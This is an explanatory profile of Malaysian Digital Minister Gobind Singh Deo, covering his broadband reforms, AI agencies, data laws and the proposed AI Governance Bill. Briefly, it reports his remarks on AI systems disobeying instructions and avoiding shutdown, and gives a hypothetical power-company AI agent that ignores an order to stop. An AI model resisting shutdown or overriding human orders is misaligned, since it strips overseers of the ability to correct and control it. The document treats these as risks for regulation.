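# Gobind Singh Deo on AI governance in Malaysia and ASEAN

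## Who is Gobind Singh Deo, and what does his ministry control?

Gobind Singh Deo is a Malaysian lawyer and politician who has served as Minister of Digital since 12 December 2023. His ministry is drafting the AI Governance Bill, which would be Malaysia's first law on artificial intelligence. In September 2026 he said he expected to put it before Parliament by the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). His opinions about AI may end up in law, and some are more pointed than one would expect from a minister who also has to promote the digital economy. Explaining the bill in October 2026, he cited the possibility that AI systems will act against human instructions and avoid being switched off, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* (2026).

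Gobind's father, Karpal Singh, was a lawyer and a leader of the Democratic Action Party (DAP), which spent decades in opposition. Gobind was born in Penang in 1973, studied law at Warwick and joined the Malaysian Bar in 1996. He won the parliamentary seat of Puchong, outside Kuala Lumpur, in 2008 and held it until 2022, when he ran in Damansara instead and won by 124,619 votes. Parliament suspended him for a year in 2009 over remarks about Najib Razak, soon to be prime minister, and he later recovered his pay through the courts. When the DAP's coalition, Pakatan Harapan, won the 2018 election, he became the first Sikh to sit in a Malaysian cabinet.

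Gobind has been the DAP's national chairman since March 2025, four months after he lost his place on the party's Selangor state committee. The secretary-general, Anthony Loke, runs the party day to day, but the chairmanship makes Gobind a senior figure in one of the parties that keep the government in office.

### The first digital portfolio, 2018–2020

Gobind was Minister of Communications and Multimedia from 21 May 2018 until the government collapsed in February 2020. People mostly remember his term for cheaper broadband.

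An internet provider without its own cables has to rent capacity from a company that has them, and the rent limits how low the provider can set its prices. One company held 90% of Malaysia's fixed broadband market in December 2017, according to the World Bank's *Malaysia's need for speed*, which called the market the most concentrated in the Asia-Pacific among countries of more than a million people. The remedy was the Mandatory Standard on Access Pricing, which caps the wholesale rent. A lower rent lets smaller providers undercut the incumbent, which then has to respond.

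Gobind inherited the caps. According to his statement quoted in *Fixed broadband prices to drop by 25%* (Ganapathy, 2018), the regulator, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), reviewed them in 2017 and intended the new ones to apply from 1 January 2018. He said Telekom Malaysia, the incumbent, asked the MCMC to reconsider some of the prices, and the decision was then left pending with the minister of the day. The caps took effect on 8 June 2018, eighteen days after Gobind was sworn in. His contribution was to let a finished reform go ahead and then to press the companies, publicly and often, to pass the savings on.

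An entry-level package cost RM119 to RM129 a month for 10 megabits per second (Mbps) before the change and RM79 to RM89 for 30 Mbps afterwards, according to the regulator's figures in Free Malaysia Today's *Average fixed broadband speed has gone up 3-fold in 17 months* (2019). The price per megabit therefore fell by at least three quarters. The regulator put the average price cut for high-speed services at 49%. The World Bank's figures for 2018 are lower, with the average price falling by a little over 30% for 30 Mbps plans and by 40% for plans above one gigabit. Both estimates exceed the 25% cut that Gobind had promised. He declared that target met in January 2019, The Borneo Post (2019) reported.

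The average fixed connection speed also rose, from 22.5 Mbps in January 2018 to 68.5 Mbps in May 2019, and subscriptions faster than 100 Mbps grew eightfold to 1.2 million. But the total number of fixed subscriptions rose only slightly, from 2.59 million in 2017 to 2.66 million in 2018, according to Malay Mail's *MCMC* (2019). So in its first year the reform mostly improved service for existing subscribers.

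It did not reach all of them at once, either. In October 2018 Gobind complained that the new packages, 34% to 56% cheaper, were open only to new customers, and that the companies had no proposal for users of Streamyx, Telekom Malaysia's older and slower service (The Edge, 2018). The same month a commentator in The Edge (2018) asked how investors would take his threats of "strict action", and why he did not leave prices to the market, as with mobile calls, which competition had made free. The worry about a minister publicly threatening companies is fairer than the comparison with mobile calls, which is weak because fixed broadband had very little competition.

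His larger project was the National Fiberisation and Connectivity Plan, a five-year programme that the Cabinet approved in August 2019 at a cost of RM21.6 billion, then about US$5 billion. Roughly half, RM10 billion to RM11 billion, was to come from a universal service fund that the regulator administers, as Ker (2019), in *Everything you need to know about the National Fiberisation and Connectivity Plan*, explained. The operators would invest the rest commercially. The Commonwealth's *National Fiberisation and Connectivity Plan (NFCP)* lists seven targets, among them:

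- an entry-level broadband package costing 1% of national income per head by 2020
- gigabit speeds in selected industrial areas by 2020 and in every state capital by 2023
- fibre running past 70% of schools, hospitals, libraries, police stations and post offices by 2022
- an average speed of 30 Mbps in 98% of populated areas by 2023

Gobind tied the plan to the idea that internet access should be a basic right. In June 2018 he had said the government would consider making it a constitutional right "if practicable", but no amendment followed. When he announced the plan, he again described access as a right, this time as a reason to connect rural and indigenous communities that operators had little commercial incentive to serve (The Edge, *Cabinet approves RM21.6b national connectivity plan*, 2019).

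On 31 December 2019, the regulator announced that it would rather award the main 5G frequencies to a single consortium of operators than divide them up, and that it expected a commercial launch by the third quarter of 2020. It wanted to stop each company from building its own copy of the same network, according to Digital News Asia's *MCMC takes forward-looking step in setting stage for 5G in Malaysia*. Duplication costs more with 5G than with 4G, because every tower needs a fibre connection (about 40% had one) and cities need many more small antennas. Operators had talked an earlier minister out of the same idea for 4G. Gobind instead sent those who came to see him to the regulator, which had already held a public inquiry, according to Digital News Asia's *Malaysian govt sees 5G as key economic enabler*, which openly favours the plan.

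The day after taking office, Gobind said the new government would repeal the Anti-Fake News Act. Najib's government had passed the law weeks before the 2018 election, with penalties of up to six years in prison for spreading false news. The Dewan Rakyat, Parliament's elected lower house, voted for repeal in August 2018. In September the upper house, the Dewan Negara, where the defeated coalition still had a majority, rejected the repeal by 28 votes to 21. The Dewan Rakyat passed it again in October 2019, and the Dewan Negara approved it that December, about nineteen months after Gobind's promise.

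### What survived the change of government

Much of this survived, though often under another name. Wholesale price regulation stayed. A plan called JENDELA followed the fibre plan in August 2020, and SoyaCincau (2020), a Malaysian technology site, interpreted it as a replacement. JENDELA had a budget of RM21 billion. The national news agency Bernama reported the regulator's new chairman as saying that the cost was close to that of the old plan "because the size of the country has not changed". The order of work did change. According to the JENDELA website, the government would first extend 4G coverage from 91.8% to 96.9% of populated areas and then turn to 5G. Broadband prices narrowly missed the affordability target. In 2021, a year after the deadline, Prime Minister Muhyiddin Yassin said that the cheapest broadband plan cost 1.1% of national product per head, in remarks published by Malaysia's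 Ministry of Finance.

Malaysia did not keep to the 5G timetable. In June 2020 SoyaCincau reported a debate over whether to drop the consortium and assign the frequencies to operators individually, and by August the regulator still had not assigned them. Muhyiddin's government settled on a single shared network, but gave the job to a new state company, Digital Nasional Berhad, instead of a consortium of operators. The repeal of the fake news law suffered the worst short-term setback when the same government brought back much of the law's content by emergency ordinance in March 2021.

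### A new ministry, without the regulator

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim created the Ministry of Digital on 12 December 2023 by splitting the Ministry of Communications and Digital in two. Fahmi Fadzil, who had headed the combined ministry, kept communications, and Gobind returned to the Cabinet as digital minister.

Dividing the agencies took a few weeks longer. Two days after the split, Fahmi confirmed that he would keep the regulator, MCMC, while the digital-economy agency, the domain registry and the data protection department would move to Gobind, according to Business Today (2023). In January 2024 the Cabinet also gave Gobind the unit that modernises government administration, as well as CyberSecurity Malaysia and Digital Nasional Berhad, the New Straits Times (2024) reported. Digital Nasional Berhad is the 5G company that had replaced his consortium.

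| Who | What they hold |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Digital (Gobind) | Government IT, personal data protection, promotion of the digital economy, the .my domain registry, technical cyber security services, oversight of Digital Nasional Berhad, and the national AI bodies |
| Ministry of Communications (Fahmi) | MCMC, and with it telecoms licences, spectrum and online content; the state broadcaster and Bernama |
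| Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) | Research policy, and the voluntary AI guidelines of 2024 |
| Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry | Investment policy, and export permits for advanced AI chips |
| National Security Council, in the Prime Minister's Department | National cyber security, through its National Cyber Security Agency |

CyberSecurity Malaysia offers technical services, while the National Security Council's agency holds the powers over national cyber security. Fahmi said in January 2024 that CyberSecurity Malaysia would need some rebranding to prevent misunderstanding.

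The division of responsibilities between ministries is also easy to change. The king sets out ministers' functions by order under the Ministerial Functions Act 1969, acting on the prime minister's advice and without a vote in Parliament. For example, the Government of Malaysia's *Perintah Menteri-Menteri Kerajaan Persekutuan (Pindaan) (No. 2) 2025* (2025) removed the law on electronic government services from the Prime Minister's Department's list of responsibilities.

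The ministry has RM1.36 billion for 2026, according to the Ministry of Finance's federal budget estimates, *Anggaran Perbelanjaan Persekutuan 2026*. More than four fifths of that is for development projects.

The important loss is MCMC, which now answers to Fahmi. Nearly everything Gobind achieved between 2018 and 2020 went through that regulator. It set the price caps, monitored the companies and ran the 5G inquiry, and he could instruct it to look for further ways to cut prices. Now, if a fake video made with AI spreads on a social network, another minister oversees the regulator with powers over the platform. The draft AI law reflects this. In November 2026 Gobind told Parliament that the bill's system for reporting AI incidents would feed into channels that other ministries already run, with the Health Ministry covering mental health and the women's and family ministry covering social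 protection (Xinhua, *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official*, 2026). He said this was to avoid overlap, but he also had few alternatives because his ministry has so few enforcement agencies of its own.

### How a bill becomes law

In Malaysia, the ministry responsible for a bill drafts it with the Attorney General's Chambers, consults other ministries and agencies, and takes it to the Cabinet. The AI bill was at this stage in July 2026. Fahmi said then that it would go to the Dewan Rakyat once ministries, agencies and the Cabinet had finished with it, and that the government would draw on its experience of writing the Online Safety Act 2025 (Haizan, 2026, *Kerajaan Bakal Bentang RUU AI, Fahmi Mahu Teknologi Berkembang Tanpa Jejas Keselamatan*).

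The first reading in the Dewan Rakyat, the lower house, is a formality. Members debate the bill's principle at the second reading, go through its clauses in committee and take a final vote at the third reading. The Dewan Negara, the upper house, then repeats the process. It can delay an ordinary bill for about a year, but it can no longer stop the bill if the lower house passes the same text again in its next session. The king has 30 days to give his assent, after which the bill becomes law without it. An act may still not apply for some time, because the minister usually chooses when it takes effect. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in December 2024, for example, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

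That leaves little time to pass the AI bill. The present Parliament first met in December 2022 and can last five years, so a bill introduced in March 2027 would have about nine months, or less if Anwar calls an early election. Gobind's party job therefore bears on his ministerial one. In August 2026 nearly nine in ten voters at a DAP congress chose to keep the party's ministers in the Cabinet, when a walkout might have forced an election, according to CNA's *Malaysia's DAP votes overwhelmingly to stay on in Cabinet* (2026). In November leaders of Barisan Nasional, a partner in the government, were pressing Anwar to dissolve Parliament. Gobind said they should resign from the Cabinet instead if they had lost confidence in Anwar, according to The Star's *No need to pressure PM to dissolve Parliament, says Gobind* (2026).

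## What AI bodies and data laws has he put in place?

The Cabinet approved a National AI Office (NAIO) on 28 August 2024, and Anwar launched it on 12 December, the Ministry of Digital's first anniversary. It was set up to coordinate AI policy across the government, advise on regulation and get more people and companies to use AI. At the launch, Gobind talked mostly about how people could use AI. He imagined it helping fishermen find the best fishing spots and farmers raise their yields, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Launches National AI Office (NAIO)* (2024).

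The 2025 budget gave the National AI Office (NAIO) RM10 million to get started. MyDIGITAL Corporation, a government company under the ministry, was to house the office for a year. MyDIGITAL's chief executive, Adrian Marcellus, called NAIO a "central authority" in the company's *Budget 2025 Accelerates Malaysia’s Transformation in AI* (2024). NAIO's first head, Shamsul Izhan Abdul Majid, came from MCMC, the regulator that Gobind no longer controls. He described a narrower role, telling reporters that NAIO was not the gatekeeper of AI in Malaysia, as Chapree reported in *National AI Office officially opens its doors* (2024). Marcellus said the first year would determine whether NAIO became a stand-alone agency or even a statutory body with regulatory power.

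NAIO had seven tasks for its first twelve months, a period that stretched to more than nineteen. They included a five-year action plan, a regulatory framework, a code of ethics and a study of AI's impact on government. The action plan came out about seven months late, and the regulatory framework became the AI Governance Bill. The other work NAIO passed to its successor includes a voluntary code of ethics, the public-sector study, a guide to preparing datasets and a primer for company boards, according to Astro Awani's *Tadbir urus AI perlu pacu, bukan halang inovasi* (2026). That is a decent output for RM10 million, but nearly all of it is non-binding guidance.

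### AI Malaysia

Anwar launched the successor, AI Malaysia Berhad, on 28 July 2026. It is a limited company ("Berhad"), so the government did not take up the idea of a statutory body, at least for now. Gobind said in June that he wanted to avoid a structure that was "too rigid" for a fast-changing technology, and to bring together experts who could work out guardrails in advance, according to The Star's *Gobind*. A company can hire more freely than a government department, and AI Malaysia gives attracting specialised talent as one reason for its new form.

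However, a company has no power of its own to fine anyone or order a product off the market. Bernama's *NAIO Set To Be Officially Institutionalised On July 28* (2026) reported that the change would give the office authority to oversee and coordinate AI affairs. Without a statute, that authority depends on ministers and other agencies cooperating.

AI Malaysia has six functions:

- strategy, policy and foresight
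- carrying out the national action plan
- governance, trust and assurance
- international partnerships
- building skills and capability
- the Malaysia AI Safety Institute

It therefore writes policy, helps deliver it and monitors progress. Combining these roles makes coordination easier, but Parliament, auditors or the press will have to check independently whether the plan is working.

The company was slow to fill its top jobs. Its board, chaired by Aireen Omar, first met on 11 September and approved a charter and interim limits on who could decide what. The chief executive, Arzumy Md Yusof, started only on 23 November. He previously ran Fave Asia Technologies, a payments business, and co-founded several Malaysian technology companies, including Billplz and SAYS, according to Astro Awani's *AI Malaysia lantik Arzumy Md Yusof sebagai Ketua Pegawai Eksekutif*. His background is better suited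 to spreading AI through the economy than to testing AI systems.

Neither the launch notice nor AI Malaysia's description of its mandate gives a new funding figure. NAIO's RM10 million was a start-up allocation for a smaller office. Funding matters most for the safety institute, because testing advanced AI systems takes specialists and computing power.

### Can one body promote AI and test it?

The Malaysia AI Safety Institute, or MY-AISafe, is meant to give regulators and organisations technical help to evaluate AI risks, according to GovInsider's *Malaysia sets up permanent corporation and safety institute*. The government announced it at the July launch. Four months later, Gobind told Parliament that the government was still developing the institute, Xinhua reported. He said it would research, test and assess safety risks, and develop evaluation methods and standards for the sectors that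 need them.

Putting the institute inside AI Malaysia gives it an incentive to avoid findings that would slow AI adoption, which its parent company exists to speed up. For example, if the institute found that a chatbot ministries were about to adopt gave dangerous medical advice, publishing the finding would slow that adoption. Managers can avoid such findings without suppressing any results, by delaying the test or choosing an easier one.

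AI Malaysia came closest to an official answer after the board's first meeting, when it said that governance and safety should make innovation easier rather than obstruct it, because businesses and public bodies will adopt AI more widely if they have confidence in it. This is plausible, since a hospital has good reason to prefer a diagnostic tool that somebody competent has tested. But the argument works only if the tester is free to report bad results, and AI Malaysia did not explain in its statement how the institute would have that freedom.

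Other countries have made similar choices. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the department responsible for the technology industry. A country with few AI safety specialists also has a practical reason to keep them together. The think tank ISIS Malaysia's *AI Governance white paper* (2024) listed a policymaking body and a safety institute as separate recommendations. Even if one body both promotes AI and tests its safety, requiring it to publish test results, or having its testers report to someone with no adoption targets, would do much to reduce the conflict of interest. The arrangement may change, since the proposed Central AI Authority would also support testing, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026).

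### The action plan

AI Malaysia's main task is the National AI Action Plan 2026–2030, which the government first called the AI Technology Action Plan. It follows a 2021–2025 AI roadmap by MOSTI, the science ministry. *National Artificial Intelligence Action Plan 2026-2030 To Be Tabled In December* (Shaharuddin, 2025) reported that Gobind expected to table the new plan in December 2025. By May 2026 he was still fine-tuning it for the Cabinet, and The Star's *AI action plan poised for 3Q launch* (2026) gave the third quarter as the new date. Anwar launched it together with AI Malaysia in July, more than six months into the period it covers.

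The plan has 28 initiatives. Half are for particular sectors, such as healthcare, manufacturing and public services, and half are for things that every sector needs, such as skilled workers, data, computing power and governance. AI Malaysia's *National AI Action Plan 2026*, the official fact sheet, sets these targets:

- extra economic growth of 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year, or about RM13 billion to RM20 billion
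- 300,000 to 500,000 new AI-related jobs
- a place in the world's top 20 for AI readiness by 2028 and in the top 10 by 2030

The growth target is the boldest. Malaysia's economy grew by about 5% in 2024, so AI would have to raise the growth rate by roughly a fifth. The effect will also be hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without AI. The jobs target depends heavily on what counts as an AI-related job, which the fact sheet does not define. It may also overlap with the target of 500,000 high-value jobs in Malaysia Digital 2030, a wider plan that Anwar launched in June 2026 (MyDIGITAL, *Malaysia Digital 2030 Launched*, 2026). Adding the two targets would probably count some jobs twice.

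The ranking is easier to check. Malaysia came 24th of 193 countries in the 2024 readiness index by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, and 26th of 36 in Stanford University's 2023 AI index, according to The Star's *Malaysia sets sights on regional AI leadership with 2026-2030 action plan* (2025). If the target refers to the Oxford index, Malaysia needs to climb only four places by 2028. Climbing another ten would be much harder. A readiness index also mostly measures whether a government is prepared to use AI, not whether its people benefit.

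The fact sheet gives no cost for any of this. The 2026 budget includes RM2 billion for a "sovereign AI cloud", meaning computing capacity under national control, but that covers only one piece of infrastructure. The accounting firm KPMG points out that owning the data centre doesn't give Malaysia control of the AI if foreign companies still supply the models and the talent.

NAIO's draft *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan 2030*, open for comment until the end of November 2025, proposed six "catalytic" initiatives that would show results within 18 months. Early steps included a medical dataset for AI diagnosis, plans for AI in selected cities and a new way for people to use government services through AI. The medical dataset would then grow into a national one. The draft also called for secured funding and a dashboard of performance indicators. Publishing the dashboard would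 be the simplest way to show whether the final plan is on track.

### Who is using AI so far?

Most of the large adoption figures the government quotes are targets for how many people a programme will reach. AI@Work, a project with Google, aims to give AI tools to 445,000 civil servants, according to The Vibes' *Nation targets regional AI leadership with 2026–2030 National Action Plan* (2025). The Sun's *Malaysia aims for regional AI leadership with 2026-2030 action plan* reported that Gobind told Parliament about a Microsoft programme designed to train nearly 800,000 Malaysians. At the AI Malaysia launch, Anwar offered three months of free premium AI tools to young people who finish an introductory course called AI untuk Rakyat ("AI for the People"), with a target of 100,000.

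Giving civil servants software licences does not by itself shorten queues at government counters. To show a result, the ministry would need to count how many people use the tools regularly and compare the speed or quality of their work with that of similar staff who don't. Course completions are a weaker measure, since people can finish an online module without changing how they work. The same will be true of completions on Rakyat Digital, a learning platform that Gobind launched in August 2026 with 19 partner organisations.

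### MY-AI Standards

On 10 March 2026 Gobind launched MY-AI Standards, an online platform for accessing more than 80 international AI standards. CyberSecurity Malaysia built it with support from NAIO, the Department of Standards and SIRIM, a government-owned testing and certification company. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as documenting an AI system's risks, so that buyers and sellers mean the same thing by "tested". Gobind called standards a "common language" for government, industry, investors and the public, according to Newswav's *M’sia launches MY-AI standards to combat deepfakes and build trust*.

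The platform begins a sequence that moves from standards to regulation and compliance, and then to legislation and enforcement. KPMG reports a 12-month deadline for demonstrable progress, which falls in March 2027, about when Gobind hopes to table the AI bill. Starting with standards makes sense because a law that demands "adequate testing" is hard to apply until someone has defined the term. But the standards aren't binding, and they help companies write policies much more than they help prove that anyone follows them. KPMG also argues that most large Malaysian organisations already have AI policies on paper, while very few can show that their systems are behaving as intended at any given moment.

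### Three laws with penalties

Gobind has had more success with binding rules on data and cyber security. He tabled three bills in 2024, and the Dewan Rakyat passed them all that year.

| Law | Who must comply | Who oversees it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security Act 2024 | Operators of critical infrastructure, and some security firms | National Cyber Security Agency, in the Prime Minister's Department | 26 August 2024 |
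| Personal Data Protection (Amendment) Act 2024 | Organisations that handle personal data in commercial transactions | Personal Data Protection Commissioner, under the Ministry of Digital | In stages: 1 January, 1 April and 1 June 2025 |
| Data Sharing Act 2025 | Federal agencies | National Data Sharing Committee | 28 April 2025 |

**The Cyber Security Act** protects computer systems whose failure would harm the whole country. It covers eleven sectors, including banking, energy, healthcare and government. In each sector, a lead body decides which operators fall under the law. Those operators must follow a code of practice, assess their risks at least once a year and be audited at least once every two years.

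An operator that learns of a cyber security incident must notify the authorities immediately, send the main details within six hours and supply a fuller account within 14 days. Failing to report can bring a fine of up to RM500,000, up to ten years in prison, or both. The Act also requires a licence for firms that sell penetration testing (breaking into a client's systems to find weaknesses) or monitor a client's networks for attacks. Licensing adds costs for small firms, but it covers only those two services, and a careless tester inside a power company's network could do serious damage.

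Gobind introduced the bill on 25 March 2024 and the lower house passed it two days later. That was very little time to examine a law with ten-year prison terms. His role largely ended there, because the agency that enforces the Act reports to the National Security Council. The Act also applies to federal and state governments, though nobody can prosecute them under it.

**The personal data amendments** are more clearly his. The data protection commissioner consulted the public on many of the changes in February 2020, in the last days of Gobind's first ministry, and Gobind brought the bill to Parliament in July 2024. Before the amendments, the Personal Data Protection Act 2010 did not require companies to tell their customers or the commissioner when they lost customers' data.

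A company must now report a breach to the commissioner as soon as practicable, which means within 72 hours under the commissioner's guidelines. If the breach is likely to cause significant harm, the company must also tell the people affected within seven days of that first report. Failure to notify the commissioner carries a fine of up to RM250,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The maximum penalty for violating the Act's basic data protection principles rose from a RM300,000 fine and two years in prison to a RM1 million fine and three years.

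An organisation must also appoint a data protection officer if it handles the personal data of more than 20,000 people, handles sensitive or financial data on more than 10,000, or monitors people regularly and systematically. Customers also gained a right to data portability, which lets them ask one company to send their data directly to another, such as when they change banks. The transfer must be technically feasible and the two companies' data formats must be compatible. A company that wants to keep its customers has little reason to make its formats compatible, so most people may be unable to use this right until the commissioner sets common formats.

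Businesses reasonably complain that the reporting rules overlap. A bank hit by hackers may have to report to the cyber security agency within six hours and to the commissioner within 72, and also meet the central bank's requirements. KPMG warns that a single AI incident could trigger several such duties with different deadlines, and the AI bill will add another. A shared reporting form would solve much of the problem without weakening any of the laws.

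The bigger weakness is that the amendments left federal and state governments exempt. A government hospital that leaks patients' records does not have to report it under the Act, as a private hospital would. Official secrecy laws can punish a civil servant who discloses the records, but they do not give patients a right to be told. The exemption is hard to defend when the government wants to use AI in public services, which will run on this kind of data.

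**The Data Sharing Act** covers part of the gap. Suppose the welfare department wants school enrolment records from the Education Ministry to find poor families who are missing out on aid. It applies in writing, naming the data and the purpose. The purpose may be to improve public services, respond to an emergency or serve the public interest in some other way. The Education Ministry then considers whether the purpose is proper and whether the welfare department can keep the records safe. It may approve the request, with conditions, or refuse it, for example because disclosure would endanger someone, expose a confidential informant or harm national security. If it approves, the welfare department may not use the records for something else or pass them on without permission.

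The Act gives the Education Ministry a legal basis to share data but doesn't require it to, so an agency can still refuse. It also doesn't require either side to ask the families or tell them. The Act can be criticised both for doing too little to speed up government and for doing too little to protect privacy. The privacy objection is more serious, because the families can't rely on the Personal Data Protection Act either. Gobind next plans to set up a Data Commission to oversee data governance, which he hoped to introduce in the last quarter of 2026. In June his ministry was still working out what legislation the commission would need.

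## Why does he want an AI law, and what would it do?

Malaysia's national rules for AI are voluntary. Gobind's ministry contributed to *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics*, which MOSTI published on 20 September 2024. The guidelines give separate advice to users, policymakers and developers, all based on seven principles: fairness; reliability, safety and control; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability; and the pursuit of human benefit and happiness.

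The Star's *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players* (2024) reports that the science minister, Chang Lih Kang, said at the launch that existing laws were adequate, though he hoped parts of the Guidelines would eventually become law. Gobind said at the same event that the Guidelines would strengthen the laws on cyber security and personal data. The Guidelines can do this only by persuasion, because no regulator can punish a company for ignoring them.

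### From guidelines to a law

Gobind first proposed guidelines for AI rather than a law. When an MP asked in July 2024 about regulating AI, he said that other countries took a "light touch" and that Malaysia would similarly set guidelines, according to Scoop's *AI guidelines will be set to ensure safe use, development* (2024). That November, an opposition MP asked about AI videos that recreate dead people with accurate voices. Gobind replied that NAIO, which was due to launch the next month, would study whether Malaysia needed new laws, amendments or standards (New Straits Times' *Digital Ministry to look into laws covering AI* (2024)).

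Some of the pressure for a law came from the law minister, Azalina Othman Said, who said in June 2025 that she had written to Gobind to propose talks on drafting one. She argued that AI works too differently from older technologies for existing legal frameworks to govern it (The Sun's *Malaysia needs comprehensive AI-focused laws*). Two weeks later Gobind said that some sectors needed legislation because their risks were higher, while standards or guidelines would be enough elsewhere (Bernama's *Detailed Report On Legal Requirements For Ai Being Prepared* (2025)). By early July he expected to need a law and hoped to have it in Parliament in the second half of 2026. He may have been moving towards a law anyway, since NAIO's study was almost finished.

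In November 2025 he told Parliament that the ministry was sorting AI issues into four groups: those that need no law, those that standards can handle, those that need regulations and those that need a new act. Teaching people to doubt what a chatbot tells them, for example, needs no law. Bernama's *AI Legislative Framework To Be Presented To Cabinet In June 2026* (2025) quoted him saying that he did not want laws that limit innovation. The sorting is sensible because Parliament takes months or years to amend an act, while a standards body can revise a testing method much faster.

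### Why he says guidelines are not enough

Gobind's main argument is that responsibility for an AI system must fall on the people and organisations that develop, provide, operate or use it. The system itself has no legal personality, meaning that it can't own property, sign a contract or be a defendant in court. He made this argument in June 2026, according to Bernama's *AI Governance Bill To Ensure Human, Organisational Accountability* (2026). He added that a safe system can become risky when someone modifies it, connects it to other systems or offers it to different users, so one check before launch is not enough.

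The first half of this argument doesn't by itself show that Malaysia needs a new law. A car has no legal personality either, and courts still hold drivers and manufacturers responsible. The difficulty with AI is that one company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third use it, and each can blame the others when something goes wrong. A law that gives each company duties in advance would help.

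His second argument is that the law should prevent harm before it happens. Existing laws can punish someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a child, but only after the child has become a victim. A safeguard in the image generator could stop them from making it. This is the better argument for a law, because companies have less reason to pay for safeguards when the victims are not their customers.

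While closing a budget debate on 28 October 2026, Gobind spoke about AI systems that disobey people and avoid being switched off, a risk that ministers seldom raise. He attributed the claim to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, without naming a particular report, and said the risk called for stronger AI ethics and safety to protect national sovereignty, Astro Awani reported. On 24 November he discussed a more familiar problem, children becoming emotionally dependent on AI companions, and said the government was working on crisis protocols and mandatory responses for high-risk uses, according to Xinhua.

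### What the consultation paper proposes

NAIO published its consultation paper on 10 July 2026 and gave the public three weeks to comment. The paper describes what the AI Governance Bill should contain, but the legal text was still to come. Two law firms, Baker McKenzie and Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), have summarised the paper in detail.

The law would cover AI systems sold, put into service, designed, developed or used in Malaysia. It would also cover a system hosted abroad if a deployer established in Malaysia uses it. A developer is anyone who materially shapes what a system can do, including a company that adapts another company's model. A deployer, which can be the same company, decides whether, where and how to use the system.

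NAIO proposes exemptions for personal use and for systems used solely for national defence or security. It does not list government departments, so the law would apparently cover a welfare office that uses AI to decide who gets aid. That would be an improvement on the Personal Data Protection Act, which exempts federal and state governments, as long as the drafters don't add the same exemption later.

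A new Central AI Authority would maintain the risk framework, support testing, investigate incidents, issue directions to reduce risks, and help organisations comply. It could delegate some of its powers to sectoral leads, which are existing regulators that know their own industries. The central bank, for instance, could write a code of practice for AI that scores loan applicants. The authority would have the legal powers that AI Malaysia, as a company, lacks.

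Developers and deployers would have to show "due regard" for five principles, which means applying them actively and in proportion to a system's likely impact:

- human dignity, including human review of important decisions
- transparency and explainability
- accountability that someone can trace to identifiable people
- safety and security
- responsible data governance

Fairness and inclusiveness, two of the seven principles in the Guidelines, are no longer listed separately. If a hiring program rejected a woman because of her ethnicity, she would have to fit her complaint under another principle or show that the program caused a harm that the law recognises.

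NAIO lists four such harms as a baseline: death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the constitution, and breach of any written law. Regulators would consider how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it would affect, how long it would last and whether it could be undone, then place the system in one of three tiers.

| Tier | What puts a system there | What follows |
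|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Someone develops or deploys it with intent to cause harm | A ban |
| High risk | Nobody intends harm, but the system creates a risk of it | Risk assessment, documentation, internal controls, human oversight, monitoring and mitigation |
| Low risk | It poses no foreseeable material harm | Due regard for the principles, with lighter compliance |

The top tier depends only on intent. A program built to clone voices for scams would be illegal. A badly made hospital program that sends heart-attack patients home would be classed as high risk, even if it killed many people, because its makers did not intend harm. An intent test keeps the ban narrow, but investigators would have to prove that a company intended harm. The ban may also add little, because people who build AI to hurt others are usually already breaking another law.

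Most of the bill's effect will come from its high-risk tier. The paper gives clinical care, welfare decisions, employment and critical infrastructure as likely examples, according to Access Partnership's *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026).

Companies would also have to report AI incidents, including near misses. A report would describe what happened, what harm could follow, how the company contained the problem and, if known, what caused it. The public could complain directly to the authority, which would record cases and look for patterns. Where a sector already has a comparable reporting system, the new one would connect to it.

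Of the proposals, near-miss reporting best fits the risk Gobind raised in October. Suppose an AI agent at a power company ignores an order to stop, and an engineer cuts it off before it damages anything. The company would have to report this if the agent could have hurt someone, and the authority could then warn other companies. Malaysia would find it much harder to learn about similar behaviour in an unreleased model that a foreign laboratory is testing.

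Finally, NAIO proposes a sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies could test new systems before having to meet every requirement. Small companies would gain the most, since few of them have compliance departments.

### How the law would treat a companion chatbot

Suppose a start-up in Kuala Lumpur takes an American company's language model, gives it a friendly personality and sells it as a companion app. A 13-year-old girl talks to it for five hours a night, stops seeing her friends and panics when her parents take away her phone.

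The law would apply to both companies. The American company is a developer because it trained the model. The start-up is a developer because it adapted the model, and a deployer because it chose to offer the app in Malaysia. The exemption for personal use includes recreation, which is how the girl is using the app. The sensible reading is that this exempts her and not the companies, but the drafters should say so.

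The start-up wants subscription fees and doesn't want to hurt the girl, so the ban would not cover its app. The app might be exempt even if the start-up had designed it to keep her talking for as long as possible, unless the law treated dependence itself as a harm. The European Union's AI Act is stricter here because it bans AI that exploits a child's age to distort the child's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm, whether or not anyone intended that effect.

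Whether the app is high risk depends on the list of harms, which doesn't include psychological harm. If dependence were the only danger, the app could end up in the low-risk tier with spam filters, and the start-up would have few duties beyond due regard for human dignity.

Now suppose the chatbot describes ways for the girl to injure herself, and she tells her mother instead of acting on them. Bodily injury is on the list, so the start-up must report this as a near miss, and the mother can also complain. The authority could investigate and bring in the Health Ministry. But the law would have done little to help the girl during the months in which she became dependent.

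Rahmat Lim & Partners describe the list of harms as non-exhaustive, so the drafters could easily close the gap by adding serious psychological harm. Gobind's remarks about AI companions, made almost four months after the consultation closed, suggest that he wants the law to cover such harm. If so, the bill should name it, because a start-up can't be expected to guess that an open list includes it.

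### Would it regulate what AI produces?

Gobind has described the bill's purpose in different ways. In February 2026 he told Parliament that a comprehensive legal framework was essential to regulate AI-generated content (Bernama, *Digital Ministry Drafting AI Governance Bill To Combat Deepfakes*, 2026). In June he said the government did not intend to regulate AI output or content directly.

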